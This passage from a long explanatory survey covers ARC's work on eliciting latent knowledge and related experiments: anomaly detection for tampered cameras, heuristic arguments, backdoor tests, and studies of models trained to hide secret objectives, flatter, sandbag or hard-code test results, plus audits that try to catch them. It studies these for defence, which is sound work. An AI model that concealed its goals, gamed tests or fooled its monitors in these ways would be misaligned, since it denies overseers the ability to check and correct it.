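One objection is that the game's result depends on what a model "knows," and intuition is not a good enough way to judge that. This matters little when the failure is obvious, but the contest rules allowed a harder case, in which tampering completely disconnects the camera and machinery from the world and puts a convincing simulation in their place. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to work out that somebody disconnected the camera. It does not have to track the diamond, which can no longer affect the video. The predictor plausibly knows that the video is false, but it is a matter of opinion whether it knows where the diamond is.

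ARC also had trouble deciding when a counterexample was new. Some counterexamples had the same structure as an old one but different details, and ARC found it ambiguous whether the entries they defeated deserved a prize. ARC admits that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The number of prizes is therefore a poor measure of the number of good ideas.

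A more serious complaint is that the worst cases are unrealistic. If each of the nine features in the contest rules independently had an even chance of being true, all nine would hold in only about 1 world in 500. The features are probably not independent, but a method could fail this test and still work in practice. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but chose the standard because nobody knows what future models will be like inside. They recommend combining several of the defeated strategies if people have to act soon.

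In the later *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before broadly superhuman AI. Even if the methods hold up, people could still apply them badly. Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup plan. He also doubts that waiting for realistic failures would teach researchers much, because he thinks a model that would try to take over a government involves nothing conceptually new compared with one that tries to hack a company to get reward.

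Critics can also point out that the counterexamples don't prove the problem is unsolvable. Each one defeats a strategy or a family of strategies, and the next idea may escape them all. ARC treated the lack of any clearly stated fundamental obstacle as a reason for optimism, but the lack of a surviving strategy is as good a reason for pessimism. The 197 entries are weaker evidence than they seem, because so many people had the same few ideas. An exchange in the discussion of the report is more telling. A reader asked for any strategy that would beat all the counterexamples, even if it required a very large amount of computation. The person who replied for ARC did not know of one, and guessed that finding one would be most of the way to a solution. The difficulty therefore does not come only from the requirement that a method use little computation.

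MIRI doubts the method itself, because proposing loss functions may be a slow way to learn what it means for a model to know something, or for a concept in one mind to match a concept in another. ARC described its own style as "algorithm-first" and MIRI's as "understanding-first". A defender of the algorithm-first approach can reply that researchers never foresee every problem, and that it is still useful to make progress on the hardest difficulty they can state. By 2026 Christiano had moved somewhat towards the understanding-first view. He writes that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work, with some effort left for fundamentally new methods.

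### Sharper for whom

The game clearly ruled out proposals, at least as solutions that work in every plausible world. It also separated cases that the 2016 discussion had treated as the same, because a builder has to say whether an honest reporter is possible in the test case before anyone asks whether training would find it.

Far more outsiders took part than before. The 2016 problem drew three short proposals from Saunders, one about entropy, and some comments. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) says that recruitment was part of the purpose. It also predicts that most players will spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, and calls the problem "pretty vaguely defined". One entrant later wrote that he had received a few short comments and no response to his analysis. But a reader of the contest announcement restated nearly every round of the game in a few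 plain sentences, which suggests the rules were clear enough to learn. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, was ARC's vice-president of research by 2026.

The record on theorems is less direct. Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*, a job notice, describes a couple of years spent mostly on an approach to ELK that formalises a kind of heuristic reasoning about neural networks, and lists papers at conferences on machine learning and theoretical computer science. That work began to run into concrete mathematical problems. The oracle game had been such a problem in 2016, but most of the contest entries were not. ARC offered a prize for two problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. It received no complete solutions, but at least a contestant could have settled them with a proof.

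## Telling apart two causes of the same output

A dishonest reporter can pass consistency checks by adjusting its answers until they agree, whereas an honest reporter's answers agree because they all describe the same predicted world. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2022, Christiano writes that examining why a reporter's answers agree had been the 2021 report's top candidate for a solution, and that ARC had since turned almost entirely to this idea. The new version has no reporter. It looks inside the predictor for the cause of a reassuring video and raises an alarm when a new video has a different cause.

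### Why the video shows a diamond

The method starts from examples in which the diamond appears to be safe and is. A picture of a diamond is a very particular pattern of millions of pixels. Several cameras show the same diamond from different angles, and it looks the same from one moment to the next. Christiano asks how the predictor's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce this pattern. One true answer is that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality. But the finished weights determine how it turns inputs into predictions, so there should also be an explanation in terms of the weights and inputs alone.

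That explanation depends on the predictor. A simple one might represent the diamond as an object and apply a rule that objects persist. A more detailed one might compute how light reflects off atoms that stay in place. Christiano calls the explanation that holds in the examples the "normal reason".

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. Even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, the unchanged picture would have a different explanation. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't move them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same.

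This method doesn't require finding the predictor's version of "diamond" or translating it into human terms, and it has no reporter that could pass training by imitating a person. But people learn only whether the usual cause is at work, and they need examples without tampering. The vault's owner might get these by starting with a weak AI. A teacher whose essay writer already copies would have more trouble, because copying would be one of the normal reasons for a high grade.

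### Best guesses in place of proofs

For a predictor that simulates physics in detail, Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that a diamond in the room now will probably be there a moment later. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a weaker kind of explanation, called a *heuristic argument*. It proceeds in steps like a proof, but uses a default guess wherever a proof would need a fact that nobody has. The main default is to assume that two things are unrelated until somebody points out a relation.

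For example, about 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N are prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs that differ by 1, but we have to revise that estimate once we notice that one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

The paper also works through a small circuit with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. Treating everything as unrelated gives each of these gates a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the estimate for the output is

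3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent.

The correct figure is 25 per cent, because only two of the eight possible inputs produce a 1. The estimate is too high because the two gates share an input and so tend to agree. Suppose we revise it using an argument that both gates are 1 a quarter of the time, rather than the 9/64 that independence implies. The estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is correct.

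Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes any set of such arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and estimates should be consistent with proven results. They know of no estimator with all six properties.

Their own attempt tracks the correlations identified in an argument and sets the others to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to 0 gives an estimate of 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2 for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Setting it to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead gives 0.42, which is at least possible. For relations among more variables, they don't know how to fill such gaps efficiently.

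Valid arguments can also mislead if somebody selects them. Suppose an estimator has to estimate the sum of 300 numbers, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the true total is 0. It starts with a guess of 0 for each number, and every argument reveals one number. If one debater argues for a high total and another for a low one, each of the first debater's arguments raises the estimate by 2, while each of the second's lowers it by only 1. After 50 arguments from each side, the estimate is 50. Christiano, Neyman and Xu conclude that people need to be careful with estimates based on untrusted arguments. This would matter for an overseer who got her arguments from the agent she was judging.

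### Flagging an unfamiliar cause

Suppose someone has found an explanation for the reassuring videos that consists of separate mechanisms. Christiano's test for a new plan then has four steps.

1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the examples in which something bad, such as tampering, might be responsible for the picture.
2. List every selection of mechanisms that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the reassuring videos. Any of these might be the full set of good mechanisms.
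3. For a new plan whose predicted video shows a diamond, find the selection that explains this video least well.
4. If that selection leaves the video unexplained, reject the plan.

Suppose that in 90 per cent of the examples no thief came, in 9.9 per cent the lock stopped a thief, and in 0.1 per cent somebody tampered with the camera. With ε at 1 per cent, every selection on the list has to include both the absence of a thief and the lock, so the test always accepts a plan that works in either of these ways. The selection that contains only those two can't explain a tampered video, so the test rejects tampering without anyone having to identify it as the bad mechanism.

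The test will also reject some good plans. If an alarm bell saved the diamond in half a per cent of the examples, the test would treat the bell like tampering. Christiano considers these rejections manageable, since trainers can lower ε if their examples are clean enough, or ask for plans that resemble the examples more closely. The selections also have to work like choosing terms from a sum, because the test would be useless if a selection could include or exclude any individual case.

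He worries more about good plans that are new. If nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the examples, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as a faked picture, and the test may reject both. A reader who commented on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* thought that in the typical important case, we would want something done for an unusual reason. Christiano had noted in the post that a system under this restriction could still do a lot, including using methods that no human understands, provided that the diamond still appeared on camera by the usual route.

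Christiano's proposed remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the examples, the two agree because both depend on the diamond being there. The revised test looks for a selection of mechanisms that explains each reading separately but not why they agree. After tampering, such a selection exists. It includes the robber's effect on each sensor but omits the fact that one robber caused both effects. After a clever defence, no such selection exists, because each reading depends on the diamond being safe, and any good explanation of the examples already uses the safe diamond to explain why the sensors agree. The test therefore flags only tampering. Christiano found this plausible for simple heuristic arguments, but put it aside until ARC knew more about what explanations would look like.

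### When the cause may be impossible to find

All this assumes that a program can tell mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for a case where that might be impossible. His best candidate is the Fermat test for prime numbers.

A number n passes the test if, for a chosen smaller number a, dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. With a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, while 15 fails because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves 8. All primes pass, and most non-primes that pass with one choice of a fail with a second. But a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than each of its factors, all divide 560.

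Suppose people knew only this test and asked an AI for a large number that passes it and has some property rare among primes but common among other numbers. They might get a Carmichael number and believe it was prime. Similarly, a search for plans that make the cameras show a diamond might find one that tampers with the cameras, if plans that actually protect the diamond are hard to find.

Evidence is harder to get here than in the 2016 oracle game, where an overseer could expose a cheat by reading z from the agent's memory. The Fermat test never finds a factor of 561, so an overseer who read its working would find no equally plain sign that 561 isn't prime. Christiano worried in 2016 that an explainer might be unable to find the fact the overseer needs in an agent's internal state, which could also happen here.

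The Rabin–Miller test is better, and it works backwards from the same calculation by halving the exponent. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. A computer that works out 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring calculates both remainders along the way, so it already has the evidence that 561 isn't prime. But people had the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a stronger one in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive the stronger test from it automatically. Training might likewise find an excellent predictor without finding any way to recognise tampering in it.

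Christiano knew of no case where two mechanisms are clearly distinct but there is no known fast way to tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. This is a very strong claim because it would have to hold for every possible circuit. Nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for others to look for counterexamples, so the lack of them is also weak evidence.

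If the claim is false, the program that training is meant to find doesn't exist, so even a loss function that rewarded honesty perfectly could not produce it. This is a simpler reason for the penalties on reporters to fail than the ones ARC found in 2021. Studying the predictor's workings would not help either. Debate and amplification would have the same problem wherever the best plans came from such a predictor, though they might fail by producing weaker systems instead of deceived overseers.

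This may not count as a failure to solve ELK, since the predictor arguably doesn't know that the diamond is gone. Christiano argues that people should try to prevent the outcome whatever they call it, and that "knowledge" is too vague a word to justify setting the case aside. He suggests making the sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond. Sensors could also be so hard to fool that only a planner trying to fool them would succeed, and that intention might be detectable even if the predictor's reasons are not. Another option is to try to define knowledge, then check that the AI understands its situation well enough to know when it is tampering.

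### Tests with planted behaviour

Detecting the cause of an output is easier to study when researchers have planted the cause. Christiano proposed a task in which an attacker trains a model to do an ordinary job but also to give a very large output on certain inputs, a hidden behaviour called a *backdoor*. A defender receives the model, a set of clean examples and one suspicious input, and must decide whether the backdoor caused the model's output on that input. This should be far easier than checking a model for a backdoor without seeing an input that triggers it. In a harder version, the defender must commit to a method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

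Christiano also suggested small versions of the vault. In one, a model predicts the readings of two sensors in a Game of Life grid. In all the training examples, the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first because a single glider has travelled from one to the other. The method has to detect when two separate gliders produce the same readings by coincidence. Christiano expected that simply training a reporter would work in these small cases, because imitating a person would be no easier than translating. The cases are useful for testing anomaly detection, and he thought a method that solved one was fairly likely to carry over to harder cases.

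Researchers have tried something similar with language models. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes models the group trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The aim is to tell from a model's internals which way it is behaving, without labelled examples of both. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests a wide range of detectors that flag cases whose internal features differ substantially from those seen in training. The detectors distinguished the two behaviours well on some tasks but not all.

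These detectors measure how unusual the model's internal features are but don't explain how it reached its answer, so their mixed results are weak evidence about whether heuristic arguments would do better. Still, the work is motivated by a problem close to the 2016 one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* gives flattery as a possible example, since a model may respond to how flattery affects its graders while they are unaware of the effect.

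### Predicting rare behaviour

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains it using a simple plan for training a safe model. Developers build a detector that labels the model's outputs as catastrophic or not, then train the model until catastrophic outputs are very rare. The plan has two weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector can fool it. And if catastrophes are rare, developers may need an impossible number of trials to find out how rare.

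ARC's post mostly deals with rarity. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, each true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm rate is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring that rate by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total. The post largely leaves aside the case where a model fools its detector. That case is the original informed oversight problem, except that the overseer here may be weaker than the agent.

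ARC's working hypothesis, the *matching sampling principle*, is roughly that every kind of network has an estimator that predicts a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same amount of time, if it is given a suitable explanation of that network. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not fully defined. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, we would expect an average output of 0 from a simple argument, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Random sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason yet to assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. This caution makes sense if a model might behave well only on inputs that look like tests.

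An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it, so ARC also has a version in which a second program builds the explanation while the network trains. This program may use as much computation as the training does. ARC describes doubling the computation as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but ELK had called for a method that added only a little.

All this rests on the belief, which goes back to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that surprising patterns have reasons. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Suppose a circuit turns 3n binary digits into another 3n, and no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, about 1,000 of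 them would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that can check short advice about why a circuit has this property. The program accepts some advice for every circuit that has the property, while for 99 per cent of random circuits it accepts none. The advice need not be a proof, because the program may also accept advice for a few circuits that lack the property. A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that with one plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

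This conjecture is far more exact than anything in the SmartVault discussion, and mathematicians could settle it. But it covers only whether a reason exists, not how to find the reason or how to tell whether a particular output arose for that reason or another one.

### An overseer that learns alongside the model

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's agenda. It is one researcher's account, written about a year after the matching sampling principle. Anomaly detection would help distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody has hacked the cameras. But nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on why models perform well at all.

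The same account describes an algorithm that predicts the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than random trials do, when efficiency is averaged over random weights. Trained networks are harder because the estimator has to account for structure in their weights. ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

Christiano still hopes to use explanations in the way he proposed in 2022. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that knowing the causes of regular patterns would help people define a loss function in terms of those causes. ARC hasn't worked on this much recently, he says, because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself below 50%. The difficulty of finding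 explanations is also the issue in the 2021 counterexample, in which gradient descent learns more efficiently than people do. ARC's answer is to have gradient descent search for the explanations too.

*Indistinguishability obfuscation*, which most cryptographers believe is possible, is an obstacle to reading explanations off a finished model. It would rewrite any program so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from watching what it does. If a network's weights were obfuscated, an overseer with full access to them would learn no more than one who saw only the outputs. In the 2016 cat picture example, the overseer could at least hope to find the hidden message in the agent's memory, but obfuscation would prevent this.

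ARC therefore plans to record each new piece of structure in the model as it forms during training. Whenever the model learned a fact, the estimator's advice would come to include it. If the model later made a harmful plan that depended on chemistry unknown to any human, the estimate of harm would already account for that chemistry. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the result an "epistemically competitive" overseer.

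This is very close to what Christiano was looking for in 2019, an overseer that knows whatever the agent knows and takes only slightly more computation to run. But his overseer was a person with a team of AI assistants and had to understand what the agent had learned, whereas the new one is a program whose explanations may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. ARC thinks such facts can probably be extracted from the training process, but has not shown this. If ARC is right, the method might even help with the plagiarised novel, because an overseer watching the training could have recorded the old book's title when the book changed the weights.

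## Experiments on what language models know

ARC has not built an overseer that records what a model learns during training, but other researchers have tried simpler methods on existing language models. Some look for knowledge about the world that a model doesn't state, which is the problem ELK describes. Others look for what a model conceals about its own behaviour, such as a secret instruction or a habit of cheating on tests. This second kind of work is closer to informed oversight.

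### Looking for truth in the activations

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, before it outputs the next word. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts one thing from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Training a probe usually requires labelled examples, which people can't provide for questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train one without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

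Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and shows the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". The probe gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training minimises

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.5 to both versions has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

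On ten sets of questions, these probes averaged 71.2 per cent correct, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead a model by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not lower the probe's. The probe seemed to have found something close to the model's latent knowledge, which is the goal of ELK.

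Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss by tracking any division of the questions into two groups. Suppose each prompt ends in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. A probe can assign 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the word is "Banana", and do the reverse when it is "Shed". This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

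This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added the two words to film reviews, the probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic test, the prompt included a fictional expert's opinion of each review, and the probes detected her opinion instead of the right answer. This is roughly what ELK's human simulator does. Christiano and colleagues suspected in 2021 that consistency checks alone could not determine the truth, and there is now a proof for this particular check.

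In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) again used labels, but trained most of their probes only on questions that people could check. Their 96 models, like those in EleutherAI's anomaly detection work, are accurate for Alice and unreliable for Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition problems is that a sum is true if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 35 = 57 counts as true. In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and measured how well the probes identified the correct answers to Bob's hardest ones.

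For Alice, the truth and the model's upcoming output are the same, so the training data cannot distinguish a probe that finds the truth from one that finds the output. ELK's two reporters likewise fit their training data equally well. In this smaller case, training usually produced the truthful probe. The best kind of probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth. Contrast-consistent search, trained on all the questions without labels, recovered 15 per cent.

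A model has to work out the true sum before it can apply Bob's rule for addition, so it is no surprise that a probe can find the sum. Another task asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's rule for that task only checks for words like "not". Knowing the correct answer doesn't help a model follow that rule, but the best kind of probe still recovered 86 per cent of the gap, compared with 81 per cent for addition. This is mildly encouraging for the case of the essay writer, which may have no incentive to represent its copying. But the same models were also trained to answer correctly for Alice, which rewarded them for knowing the truth, and the essay writer has no similar task.

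### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge and to deny having it when asked. The quirky models, by contrast, give wrong answers but do not deny anything. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another gives advice suited to a user of one sex but denies knowing the user's sex. A third follows an instruction, such as to reply in three sentences, that is given in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits). A smaller model, the auditor, sees the conversation and the output of an elicitation method, and tries to guess the secret.

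All three mainly test informed oversight, since the secret explains why the model replies as it does. The Base64 instruction most resembles the hidden message of 2016. Base64 is not encryption, so Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that could not decode it. The user's sex is also a fact about the world, so that case partly tests ELK too.

The most effective methods made the model continue a text. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. A variant has the model write the user's next line, in the hope that it learned to keep the secret only in its own lines. With either method, the auditor could guess the user's sex or the hidden instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. Almost nothing worked when the auditor asked directly for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that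 strongly suppressed one English word, and they had more success when they asked for it in another language.

Tools for reading activations helped less when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the secret may not be in the activations then. The tools helped more on ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to write its reply. An overseer may therefore learn more by looking inside a model while it acts than by questioning it afterwards, as in the oracle game.

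In an earlier draft of the study, these tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the training data was almost entirely the word game, which biased the model's activations towards the secret. Most of the advantage disappeared when Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, so how easily a method finds a secret can depend on how the experimenters planted it.

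### Models that read other models

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something very like ELK's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, along with a question about them in ordinary language. It learned from about a million examples, none of which came from a model with a secret. The examples were of three kinds: questions about the other model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and guesses at the words just before or after a passage.

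The oracle still did better on the three secrets than earlier tools for reading activations. It named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best of those tools, and identified the hidden instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. On two of the three secrets, it matched or beat the best method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For a model with eight billion parameters, training took ten hours on a single high-end chip, so the method would probably meet ELK's condition on how much computation training can use.

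However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might use the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from the text alone. Guessing nearby words may even be good practice for this reconstruction. Such an oracle would resemble the human simulator. The secret word is a fairly good test because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The hidden instruction is a weaker test because the prompt contains it in Base64, and an oracle that recovered those characters might be able to decode them.

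### Audits for hidden behaviour

Auditing a model is much easier for someone who already knows that it is hiding a word. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave the model to four teams without telling them its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In a different game, auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

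People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor's job to an AI agent. They made 56 models for it to investigate by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching a behaviour and two ways of training a model not to confess. Some models flatter the user, and some have a slight bias towards Russia's interests. Others, given a programming problem that has no solution, write the expected test results into the program and present it as finished. This closely resembles the copied essay, because the work passes the check and only its author has a record of how it was produced.

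The agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with conversation alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned theirs from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

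Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence that a tool had found. For the models that faked their test results, one tool identified an activation feature related to input and output formats in programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The right piece of evidence was conclusive in the 2016 examples, but evidence in an audit may only suggest where to look, so the overseer still has to work out what to suspect.

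### Training models to admit things

Researchers have also returned to the 2016 idea of training a system to report on itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used *self-report fine-tuning*, which trains a model on 770 examples of admitting to a factual error in its previous answer. The researchers then gave models hidden objectives in their instructions and interrogated them. The trained models admitted to the objectives almost every time, even when their instructions told them to keep quiet and gave them a false one to offer instead. Without this training, the rate was close to zero.

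This training uses errors that people can check, in the hope that the honesty will carry over to conduct they can't check. ELK's simplest proposal relies on the same hope when it trains the reporter on easy questions. In this experiment the honesty did carry over, though the objective was written in the model's instructions, so an honest model only had to repeat it. Prefilling was close to useless here, although it had worked more than 90 per cent of the time on two of Cywiński's secrets.

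A model trained to behave in a certain way may have no description of that behaviour to repeat. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) studies this case. The researchers start with many copies of one model and train each copy to have a different known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then train a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, meant to make any copy describe its own behaviour. To test the adapter, they add it to copies that were not used to train it and have another model score the descriptions.

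The adapter resembles the separate explainer that Christiano considered in 2016, except that it works inside the agent. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly trains an honest persona within the model instead of an outside decoder. A model that describes itself can use whatever it already computes, which might help with Christiano's worry that an explainer would have to be much more sophisticated than the agent. But the adapter learns from behaviours that the trainers chose and described. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the harder case of changes that nobody deliberately introduced.

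### Knowledge that nobody planted

Some models withhold knowledge without experimenters training them to. Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or to make false statements about them, but the models occasionally answer correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 questions on such subjects and lists more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. Eliciting these facts is a test of ELK because they are about the world.

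Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller of the two main models produced 26 per cent of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it produced 73 per cent. Those examples did not mention the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model.

Some methods may have worked for reasons that had little to do with honesty. Filling the prompt with earlier conversations on random subjects also made the answers more truthful, perhaps because the models had learned to give censored answers mainly at the start of a conversation. Having the model write the user's next line, which had worked well on planted secrets, made its answers less honest, because one model tended to stop after a few words and the other went on to write a censored reply. No method got rid of all the false answers.

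### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that measures how a pattern of activations affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens picks out the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them.

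Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts form a small set that the model can report and reason with, and that it lacks this access to most of its processing. They compare the set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the set in a band of the model's intermediate layers, where Mallen's probes also worked best.

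The lens could serve either problem, because a concept that a model is ready to mention may concern the world or the model's own plans. It seems well suited to finding secrets that the model has a word for but withholds. It is less promising for the SmartVault, because the lens identifies a concept by its effect on the model's output, and the predictor may track the diamond in a form that has no such effect. If most processing does stay outside the workspace, a reporter that read only the workspace could miss the theft.

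Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but according to OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra, written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

### When people lack the concept

In all the experiments with a success rate, the researchers knew the right answers, either because they had planted the secret or because they could look up the fact. *MechELK* (2026), for instance, claims to identify a model's hidden knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive, a figure that cannot be calculated without known answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that if they tested a method on questions that defeat human experts, they would have no correct answers to check its results against.

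"Sandwiching" partly gets around this problem by having non-experts use the method and experts grade the results. The non-experts don't know the answers, but they usually still understand the concepts. Everyone involved in these experiments knows, for example, what a sum, a flatterer or a protest is.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under several labelled levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asks it for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator, better than any existing overseer. The paper describes its aim in terms of ELK's direct translator and human simulator. But a model that extrapolates from weak human judges to strong ones may learn to satisfy a very good human judge, who would still be fooled by tampering that no human understands.

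The best example of people who lacked the concept comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers searched AlphaZero's internal state for concepts missing from human games and kept those they could teach to another program. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts, along with some of AlphaZero's analysis, to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four played such positions better afterwards.

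So people can learn some concepts from a machine's internals. But the researchers considered only concepts with a simple mathematical form, and dropped those they could not teach to a program. They could also use AlphaZero's choice of move to judge whether a grandmaster had improved. The vault's owner has no such standard, and teaching her might take too much effort. Nobody in the chess study asked AlphaZero a question in human terms and checked whether the answer was honest.

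In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of some behaviour. Then they ask the model what the word means. One such word stood for single-sentence answers, and the model offered the seemingly mistaken synonym "lack". *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts that the replies became much shorter when researchers asked for "a lack answer".

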